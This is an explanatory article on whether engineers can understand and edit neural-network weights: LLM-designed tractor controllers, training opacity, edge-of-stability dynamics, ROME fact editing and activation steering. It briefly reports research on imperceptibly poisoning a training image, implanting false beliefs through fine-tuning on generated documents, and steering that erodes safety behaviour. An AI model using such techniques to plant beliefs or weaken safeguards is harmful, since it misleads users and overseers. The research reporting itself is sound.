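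Each model started from a network with every weight at zero and could not run code. The prompt described the tractor's steering and its delays, explained the inputs and outputs, and invited the model to use control theory. A model could propose up to 25 complete sets of weights. After each one, Oksanen's software simulated the tractor on 64 paths and reported the errors. Both models worked out a design in the first four turns, then mostly adjusted one quantity at a time.

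Astra's final network uses 53 of the 253 weights and Fable's uses 50. On 512 simulated paths that the models had not seen, neither network strayed more than 2 metres from the path, which would have counted as a failure. Astra's network had an average error of 4.9 centimetres and Fable's had 7.0. Pure pursuit, a classic steering rule, also averaged 7.0, and the best network trained by reinforcement learning averaged 2.8. A random search that started from the blank network failed on every path, even with 1,000 simulations.

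An engineer can understand the two networks because they follow a familiar plan. One group of weights uses the tractor's position, its heading and the curve ahead to calculate what the wheel angle should be, and another turns the wheels toward that angle. In Fable's network, two identical units do most of this turning. Each multiplies the commanded angle, as a fraction of 30 degrees, by −0.258, and each has an output weight of 10. Suppose the tractor is on a straight path with its wheels straight, but the commanded angle is 3 degrees to the left. The units contribute 2 × 10 × (−0.258) × 0.1, or about −0.52. The function at the output compresses this to −0.47, so the command swings back to the right at about 7 degrees a second. An engineer can therefore predict that halving −0.258 would roughly halve the correction.

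Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that a model may find a successful edit by search rather than by understanding. Oksanen's measurements are evidence against that here, because the numerical strengths Fable had stated for the parts of its controller matched the measured ones to within 3%. The evidence is still limited, since Oksanen ran only one session for each model and starting network.

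These measurements describe small deviations from straight driving. For sharp bends and large errors, the evidence comes from the simulations and a field test. On 12 November 2026 a real tractor drove for 51 minutes on a sloping field in Freising, Germany, switching between eight controllers, and nobody had to intervene. Average errors ranged from 12.6 to 27.8 centimetres, and Fable's network had the largest. All eight controllers drifted sideways on the slope because the networks have no memory in which a steady error could build up and prompt a correction. The models had designed for flat ground, as in the simulations.

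A network that a language model has edited isn't necessarily readable. Oksanen also asked both models to repair a network that had been trained for a tractor with faster steering and failed on 352 of the 512 paths. Astra rescaled groups of weights and left 220 in use, so the network remained hard to read. Fable set 227 weights to zero and wrote a new controller with 25. Both repairs worked, though Fable's failed once. Ten separate runs of Fable then attempted the repair without any simulation. All ten correctly identified the lag between the command and the wheels as the cause, but only two produced a network that completed every path.

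### How size and task structure helped

The adding network can be explained largely because of the structure of its task, even though it has about 900 times as many weights as the tractor controller. Modular addition repeats exactly, so waves can represent it, and the network performs essentially the same operation at each of five frequencies. One formula therefore covers thousands of weights. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the idea to modular multiplication, where a special kind of logarithm turns products into sums. The small number of possible questions also helped, because researchers could check an edit against all of them.

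Nobody can list every input to the tractor controller, since positions and angles vary continuously. Small size matters more here, because an engineer can follow 50 active weights by hand. But a network of the same size trained from scratch used 252 of its 253 weights, and Oksanen regards such controllers as black boxes. Training Astra's design further reduced its average error from 4.9 to 3.1 centimetres but made most of its zero weights nonzero, which made the design harder to read.

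Larger networks are harder for language models too. Oksanen cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on networks of about 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers, but could not yet repair language models by editing their weights.

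In both successful cases, people already had a theory of the task. Nanda and colleagues could recognise waves because mathematicians have long used them to describe things that repeat, and Oksanen could check a steering law against control theory. There is no comparable theory of the right reply to every prompt, so someone reading a language model's weights has much less idea what to look for.

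## Why the training rule does not explain the trained network

Engineers who can't read a network's weights still know exactly how training changed them. At every step, the program applies the same rule to every weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate, η, is a number engineers choose to set the size of the steps. In the exclusive-or example it was one eighteenth.

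The training rule covers only one step. Each step changes the weights, which changes the gradient, so the program has to compute it again. For a realistic network, nobody has a formula that jumps to step 10,000 without going through the steps before it. Even when a rule is much simpler and anyone can carry it out, its results can be hard to guess from looking at it. Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl give an example in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Their rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself and then by 4, and repeats this with the result. Ten rounds turn 0.51 into about 0.53, but they turn 0.52 into 0.996.

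### Where Stein and Raidl think the opacity comes from

According to Stein and Raidl, learning opacity can concern the exact path of the weights, the speed of training, or a visible change such as the late jump in accuracy when a network learns modular addition. They trace it to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to outside conditions (for a network, its training data).

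A network's designer has the starting weights, the data and the code, and can run the whole training process again. A weather forecaster, by contrast, never knows the exact state of the atmosphere, and small measurement errors can grow until they ruin the forecast. Stein and Raidl accept this difference, but they complain that designers often can't anticipate even roughly what a choice will do until they have tried it.

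Each weight affects the gradient of the whole network, which in turn changes the weight. In the exclusive-or network, for example, correcting v2 changes the next correction to b, and correcting b changes the next correction to v2. In a large network, the correction to one weight can depend on all the others. Stein and Raidl compare this feedback to predators and prey, where hunting reduces the number of prey and scarce prey make hunting harder. Such feedback often prevents scientists from deriving a formula for how the parts of a natural system will develop. Stein and Raidl suggest that it may do the same in machine learning, leaving researchers to rely on experiments. Experiments can be biased toward the results researchers hope to show, and some findings have failed to replicate.

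The content and order of the training data both affect how the trained network behaves. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its performance on new images depended on whether they began with regular shapes, such as squares and circles, and on when they switched to irregular ones. In another, Koh and Liang altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the model's predictions flipped on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that people can't always tell what effect data will have by looking at it. That seems right, but Koh and Liang calculated the alteration to flip those predictions, so its effect could be predicted mathematically.

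### What the initialization experiments found

Engineers usually draw the starting weights at random from a distribution whose width they choose. Most of Stein and Raidl's evidence about the starting point concerns this choice, which they call the initialization strategy.

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), Glorot and Bengio compared two ways of setting the starting weights in networks with five hidden layers. Their new method made the starting weights between layers of equal size about 1.7 times as large as the usual method did. The table gives the error on test images for networks whose activation function was the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve.

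| Dataset | Usual strategy | New strategy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 27.15% | 15.60% | 11.55 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.76% | 1.64% | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.90% | 52.92% | 2.98 |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 70.58% | 68.57% | 2.01 |

Stein and Raidl's figure of up to 12% comes from the first row. The other differences are much smaller, and even the first-row difference nearly disappears with softsign, a gentler activation function, which gave errors of 16.27% and 16.06% on the shapes.

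*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the network that trained under one strategy and failed under another. It had 30 layers and used relus. The strategy that failed was a version of Glorot and Bengio's improvement, which assumes that units pass on their totals unchanged. Relus discard the negative totals, which on average halves the mean square of the signal at each layer, so the signal's typical size shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. The gradients shrink in the same way as they pass back through the network, and training stalled. He and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by √2 to cancel this shrinkage, and the network trained. Both strategies worked with 22 layers, and in a 14-layer network their final error rates were almost the same, at 33.90% and 33.82%.

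### Is a different strategy a small change?

Sensitivity to initial conditions normally means that a small change in the starting state leads to very different behaviour later. A strategy is a distribution rather than a state, and Stein and Raidl acknowledge that their argument depends on what counts as a small change. They think changing one parameter of the distribution qualifies.

That is hard to accept for the 30-layer network. Multiplying by √2 makes every weight 41% larger, and the effect compounds from layer to layer. The effect was also predictable, since He and colleagues worked out the remedy with a few lines of algebra. Designers therefore had a good reason for their choice, although Stein and Raidl write that finding the right initialization is often a matter of guessing. But the algebra is reliable only at the start. Glorot and Bengio point out that their own version stops holding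 once training begins, because the weights and activations are no longer independent. They also couldn't explain why the layers of their hyperbolic tangent networks saturated one after another, meaning that the units got stuck near the flat ends of the curve.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two identical copies of an image classifier, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies' final weights meaningfully different. Blending the two sets of weights produced a network with a higher training error than either copy. Reordering one copy's units to match the other's didn't remove this increase in error, so the copies probably weren't the same network with its units in a different order.

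But this sensitivity is more limited than the word "chaos" suggests. Small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training, and the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues also trained the networks until they performed about equally well. The tiny change affected which network training produced much more than it affected the network's score.

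Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity in machine learning "may be irreducible", because removing the three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. But the opacity might still be reduced with those properties in place, since people can understand a process without making it simpler. For example, the standard equations for predators and prey describe how the two populations rise and fall without following any single animal. Stein and Raidl mention this in a footnote and suggest that finding the right level of detail could help with neural networks too. This approach has already worked on one of the puzzles they list, how training can succeed at the edge of stability.

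### The edge of stability

Suppose a network has one weight, at a distance x from its best value, and the error is ½λx². The graph of the error is a bowl, and λ is its curvature. The gradient is λx, so the training rule gives

new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so with positive curvature, training is stable only if λ is below 2/η. For λ = 10, a learning rate of 0.19 gives a factor of −0.9, and 0.21 gives −1.1. In both cases the weight crosses to the other side of the minimum at every step, but it gets closer each time with a learning rate of 0.19 and further away with 0.21.

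| Steps taken | x when η = 0.19 | x when η = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. If the error is bowl-shaped in every direction, this formula applies separately to each main direction of curvature, so the direction with the largest curvature determines whether training is stable. Researchers call this largest curvature the sharpness. According to traditional theory, successful training should keep the sharpness below 2/η.

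Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness in real networks during full-batch training, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. The sharpness tended to keep rising as long as it was below the threshold. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping it below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under about 0.0009, which would make training very slow.

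In a smaller network with a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold was 200. When the sharpness reached it, the weights began to swing back and forth in the steepest direction, a little further each time, as the formula predicts. About 215 steps later, the error spiked. If the bowl had kept its shape, the swings would have kept growing without limit. Instead, training recovered, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 while the error went up and down from step to step but fell over the long run. In another run, the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

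Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found this pattern in many kinds of network. They had chosen every setting and could state the training rule in one line, but they couldn't explain why the sharpness kept rising or why training recovered.

### Why the swings do not grow forever

The formula assumes a fixed curvature, but in a real network the curvature changes as the weights move. In 2023 Alex Damian and colleagues showed that this change explains the recovery. When the weights swing across a steep valley, the gradient also pushes them toward places where the valley is less steep.

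Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, mentions an example small enough to follow by hand. It has two weights, x and y, and its error is ½yx² − εy, where ε is a small positive number. The curvature in the x direction is y, so y plays the part of the sharpness. The training rule becomes:

new x = (1 − ηy)x

new y = y + η(ε − ½x²)

While x is close to zero, y rises by about ηε per step. Once y passes 2/η, the swings in x grow. When x² exceeds 2ε, y starts to fall. After y drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, and then y starts to rise again. Only the square of x affects y, so swings in either direction have the same effect.

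This is a feedback loop of the kind that Stein and Raidl describe. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, write it in a form like the predator-prey equations. The loop's averages are much easier to find than its individual steps. Over a full cycle, y returns to roughly where it started, so the upward and downward pushes on it must cancel, which makes the average of x² about 2ε. The swings also return to their original size, which requires y to average about 2/η.

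### What later theory can predict

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, applied this kind of averaging to neural networks. They didn't try to predict each swing, since the details are often chaotic when the curvature reaches the threshold in several directions at once. They derived an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, which they call the central flow. When one direction is at the threshold, the equation is

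rate of change of the weights = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at 2/η, so researchers can calculate it without measuring any swings. In Berthier's example, σ² equals 2ε, as before.

In tests on six small networks of different designs, three for images and three for sequences, the central flow generally stayed close to the real weights and predicted both the smoothed error and the size of the swings. The usual approximation, which leaves out the swings, drifted away from the real weights. The central flow also separates two effects of the learning rate. Raising the rate moves the weights along their path faster, but it also lowers the limit on the sharpness, which changes the path. An engineer can therefore predict that cutting the learning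 rate at the edge of stability will let the sharpness rise, and can predict how far it will rise if training continues for long enough.

These predictions take a lot of computation, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues could calculate central flows only for small networks and datasets. The predictions were less accurate at high learning rates and in networks with ReLUs. The theory covered only full-batch training, although engineers nearly always train on small random batches. It also assumed that sharpness rises during training without explaining why.

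Work in 2026 has filled some of the gaps. *Rod Flow* and *Edge Flow* both track how the size of the swings changes. This lets *Edge Flow* reproduce the sharpness's initial overshoot of the threshold, which the central flow smooths out. Berthier identified conditions under which gradient descent should approach the central flow as ε goes to zero. The derivation is not a proof, and Berthier notes that the prediction fails in some artificial examples. Regis and Chewi extended central flows to training methods with momentum (carrying over part of the previous steps), including the widely used Adam and AdamW. They also found that averaging the rod flow gives nearly the same swings as the central flow. In one small network, about 250 steps of averaging were enough.

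Researchers have made this part of training much easier to understand without removing the feedback, which is evidence that feedback is not a permanent barrier. But the theory describes the error and its curvature, not what the network learns. Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that it shows the learning rate controls a pressure toward lower sharpness, but not how that pressure affects learning. An engineer who cuts the learning rate can predict the new limit on the sharpness, but not which of the network's answers will change.

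## Changing one fact in a language model

Engineers can also try to change a single answer by editing the model's weights directly. The obvious approach is to find where the model stores a fact and rewrite it there. Researchers have tried this on simple statements, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their experiments directly test whether engineers can work out where to change a fact from where the model stores it.

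### Causal tracing

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a block of units called an MLP. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which of these activations matter when a model recalls a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

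1. Run the model normally and save its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token replace the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers with the saved ones, and see how far the probability recovers.
4. Do the same for every other token and group of layers.

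If one restoration raised the probability to 0.462, it would have recovered half of what the noise removed. Like activation steering, tracing changes activations but not weights.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the 15th layer's activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLPs in the middle layers contributed much more than attention did. They concluded that these MLPs detect the subject and output what the model has memorised about it.

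### ROME

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP. They treat this matrix, W, as a memory that takes a list of activations k, the key, and returns another list Wk, the value.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, an engineer first needs a key k\* for the Space Needle, which is the average of the activations it produces after various short snippets of text. The engineer then uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" without greatly changing what else it outputs about the Space Needle. The last step is to change the matrix:

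new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the updated matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the numerator and denominator cancel. The update is called rank-one because it shifts all outputs along a single direction, v\* − Wk\*, by an amount that depends on the key.

The side effects are easiest to see without C. If k\* has length 1, the formula becomes

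new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ.

For another key q, also of length 1, the output changes by (k\*·q)(v\* − Wk\*). If the overlap k\*·q is 0.3 and the edit changes the output for the Space Needle by (2, −1), the output for q changes by 30% of that, or (0.6, −0.3). The output stays the same only for keys at right angles to k\*.

C reduces this effect for common keys, partly by increasing it for rare ones. If C gives the direction of q ten times the weight of every direction at right angles to q, the change to q falls from 30% to about 3%. But the change to a third key, which also overlaps k\* by 0.3 and is at right angles to q, rises to about 33%.

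An engineer can calculate all of this exactly for one matrix. But the effect of a 3% or 33% push on the model's answers depends on every later layer, so the engineer has to run the edited model to find out what it is.

In 7,500 test edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one nearly every time, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the original answer, that answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. But the edits worked in only one direction, so changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle does not change the landmark it gives for Seattle.

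Edits to the middle layers carried over best to rephrased prompts, and these were roughly the layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Tracing did not predict where edits would work

That agreement was between averages. If most facts trace to the middle layers and most edits work well there, the averages will match even if tracing doesn't help engineers decide where to edit a particular fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing results with editing success for each fact.

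The experiment used GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights in 28 layers, and 652 facts that the model already got right. The researchers traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one, trying the edit at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest increase possible.

Edits at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, averaged 99% success. The average was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, although tracing located many facts far from layer 6. At layer 6, the correlation between an edit's success and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits did very slightly worse when tracing located more of the fact there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this by only 0.1 percentage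 points.

The case against tracing is probably weaker than it looks from these numbers. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation to explain, and much of it may come from the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also scored the edits on rephrased prompts, where success varied more. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of that variation, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. Restricting the main analysis to the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects made no real difference either.

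Perhaps tracing would be more useful for a different kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried four variants, which they illustrate with a university in Madrid that the model correctly places in Spain:

- Tracing reversal trains the model to give whatever answer it gave when the university's name was noisy.
- Fact erasure makes "Spain" less likely.
- Fact amplification makes "Spain" more likely.
- Fact forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even when the name is noisy.

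Tracing helped slightly with fact forcing, a task that closely copies the tracing procedure and has little practical use. It explained up to 3.2 points of extra variation there when the researchers edited by fine-tuning, and at most about 1.5 points in the other tasks. Even for fact forcing, an engineer would do better to ignore tracing and always edit the same early-to-middle layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since each layer adds to a running total. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left this hypothesis for others to test. The exclusive-or network shows how it could be true. Changing any one of three numbers was enough to reach the target, so the success of one change didn't show that the original answer was stored in that number.

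### Better ways to find the right place

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, but not where to intervene. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related criticism that tracing depends almost entirely on how a model uses an activation rather than on what information the activation contains. Tracing also seems to follow words rather than concepts, since models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

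The wording of a prompt can change which layer tracing identifies. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), tracing in GPT-2 XL identified layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three sentences about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. An engineer who has to pick one layer would therefore get a different recommendation depending on the wording, though these are only a few examples from a demonstration of a software tool.

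Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the strongest reply to Hase and colleagues in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They confirmed the doubts about tracing in three newer models with 7 to 9 billion weights, where edits guided by it often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But they also tried another way of choosing where to edit. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, then fine-tuned only the MLPs in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. The model presumably looks up the sport in those layers.

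Edits to the lookup layers held up better than edits guided by tracing when Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. This advantage mostly disappeared when the edits reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf. The retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks.

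The two results are compatible. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether a model gives the new answer to a prompt, which an engineer can achieve by editing almost any layer. Guo and colleagues found that the choice of location has more effect on whether the old answer remains elsewhere in the model. Knowing where to edit therefore seems to help if that knowledge comes from an account of how the model retrieves the fact.

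Researchers have continued to use both approaches. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) chose individual neurons instead of whole layers and reported better edits than earlier methods based on tracing. *Moir* (2026) still used tracing to choose layers in six models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying edits and measuring the results.

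### What a single edit can break

Earlier researchers had noticed that a single ROME edit could ruin a model if the subject was one token long and came first in the prompt. Benz and colleagues tested this pattern on three new edits. Only the edit that put China in Antarctica fitted the pattern, and it was the only one that did serious damage. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold.

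The fault was in the denominator of ROME's formula. If the denominator is far too small, the update is far too large. In the China edit, the update was about a thousand times its normal size. A corrected version of ROME brought the measurements back to normal. Researchers could explain this side effect only after seeing it, but the explanation then let them predict and prevent new cases.

Other problems are harder to see because the edited model gives the desired answer. Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. "South" became the leading candidate at layer 42 in the original model, but "Germany" took the lead by layer 24 in the edited one. The edited model was therefore probably not recalling the new fact the way the original recalled the old one.

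Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the usual tests also overstate how well edits work. Those tests feed the model the earlier words of the correct answer while scoring the later ones, and cut off the output at the correct answer's length. When Yang and colleagues let models write freely and used another model to judge the whole answer, average success on questions the models had previously got wrong was 38.9%, compared with 95.6% under the usual tests. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen but then kept repeating his name.

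The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% |

In these experiments, single edits did little harm to unrelated answers, but 1,000 edits with any of the three methods destroyed nearly all the unrelated knowledge that Yang and colleagues tested.

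### Why repeated edits interfere

The overlap between keys helps explain this collapse. Suppose an engineer edits the value for the Space Needle's key and then the value for q, which overlaps that key by 0.3. The second edit, made without C, moves the Space Needle's new value by 30% of q's change, so the first edit is no longer exact. Yang and colleagues saw this kind of loss when they used MEMIT to edit 100 answers in five batches. The first batch initially worked well, but its success fell sharply as they added the other four. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by making edits sparser so that they overlap less.

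*KLOD* (2026) cites evidence that editing can also harm reasoning and question answering, and suggests that small shifts in unrelated outputs may build up over many edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of general abilities to a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, protecting those directions preserved much more of the models' abilities.

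Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, worked out an upper limit on how large the weights can grow over a series of edits. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only logarithmically if each edit takes account of earlier keys, as in the best existing methods. With their method, which updates the weights one edit at a time but gives the same result as solving for all the edits together, the limit doesn't rise.

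In Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, this method still had a 91.3% success rate after 10,000 edits. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000. But only 49.0% of the edits carried over to rephrased prompts, and the model kept its original answer to unrelated prompts just 8.8% of the time, a figure that was already as low as 11.3% after 1,000 edits. These scores for unrelated prompts are hard to interpret without one for the unedited model. Park and Jo point out that a low score on a similar measure may partly reflect facts the model never knew. Still, a model can do almost as well as before on general tests while many of its individual answers change.

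### When a changed fact should change other answers

An edit should change more than the edited sentence. A model that really treated the Space Needle as a Paris landmark should also give different directions to it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this consistency by giving Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model for work that depended on the fact, such as code for a smart oven or a bakery's maintenance budget.

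Edits with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, often changed one aspect of a fact without changing what followed from it. Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents written as if the new fact were true worked much better, even though it didn't involve finding where the model stored the original. But the fine-tuned model also brought up the new fact in answer to unrelated questions, unless Slocum and colleagues marked the generated documents and mixed in ordinary web pages.

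It isn't always clear which other answers should change. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues dealt with this by describing in detail, for each false fact, a world in which it was true. Even so, the model they trained on the gravity example used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

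## Adding a direction to a model's activations

Editing methods such as ROME change a model's weights to alter a particular fact. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a layer's activations at every token. Engineers usually use it to change something broader, such as how concise or cautious the answers are. In the exclusive-or network, steering had a wider side effect than any of the weight changes. Steering a language model also changes many things at once, but researchers can now predict some of those changes.

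### How engineers compute and add a direction

The usual method compares activations with and without the behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. One prompt in a pair expressed the behaviour and the other suppressed it. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the second set from the first, and averaged the differences over all the pairs. Dividing this average by its length gives a direction v of length 1. Steering then changes a layer's activations h to

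new h = h + α·n·v,

where n is the typical length of the activations at that layer and α is the strength.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and the average difference was (3, 4). Its length is 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). With n = 100 and α = 0.05, the engineer adds 0.05 × 100 × v = (3, 4) at every token.

The subtraction should cancel what the two sets of prompts share, but it keeps any accidental difference between them. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created such a difference on purpose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by taking about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The direction then pointed mostly toward the topic, and its steering score fell by 46%. They reduced the drop to 12% by keeping only the parts of the direction along which the intended concept varied more than other concepts.

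A clear difference between the two averages doesn't guarantee that steering will work either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) studied 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference and how well steering worked.

Engineers generally find a suitable strength by trial and error. Ong and colleagues raised it until the text became repetitive or its perplexity rose by more than 20%. Depending on the behaviour, this limit was 0.8% to 6% of the typical activation length in one model and 30% to 80% in another. They steered near the middle of each network, for example at layer 16 of 34, because steering changes behaviour reliably only at some layers.

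In the *AxBench* tests (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), stronger steering consistently made answers less relevant to the user's request. As steering in later layers got stronger, the intended concept also kept becoming more prominent in the text, but in earlier layers it became more prominent and then less so.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The best-known demonstration is from May 2024, when Anthropic put a steered version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model online for 24 hours. Its researchers had found a combination of neurons that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge, and they increased its activation. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the model would suggest spending $10 on the bridge toll, and it wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge. Anthropic called steering "a precise, surgical change", in contrast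 to prompting and fine-tuning. The change to the activations was precise, but most answers mentioned the bridge, even when it was irrelevant. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), examined whether the technique could reduce social biases.

AxBench compared steering with the alternatives on two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models from Google, using 500 concepts per layer. A language model rated how well each answer included the concept and followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score runs from 0 to 2, and one low rating lowers it sharply.

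| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains small changes to activations | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Anthropic had used one to find the bridge feature. The difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept but poor at making the model write about it, so recognising a concept in the activations and controlling it are evidently different problems.

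Later work has improved steering considerably. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's score, but not to prompting's, by choosing and labelling autoencoder features more carefully. They note that the comparison may favour prompting, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, narrowed the gap with a better training objective.

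In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) outperformed prompting with a steering method that imitates it. They measured how much a prompt shifts the activations at each token, and found large shifts at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same shift to every token. They then trained a method that adjusts the shift at each token, and applied it at every layer. It scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting on the smaller Gemma model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. It didn't consistently beat prompting on instructions about format, but combining steering with a prompt worked better there than the prompt alone.

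The improved directions of Xenos and colleagues still scored lower than prompting on AxBench, for example 0.84 against 1.03 on a Gemma model, but scored higher on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. Whether steering is the better choice therefore depends on the method and the task. These scores measure how well an engineer can produce a chosen effect without making the answers irrelevant or garbled, so a model could score well and still have become more willing to help with something dangerous.

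### Measuring the effects on 67 behaviours

*SteeringSafety* (2025) looked for this kind of damage in three models. Of 990 measurements of things that steering wasn't meant to change, 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 stayed the same. The harmful changes were also larger on the whole.

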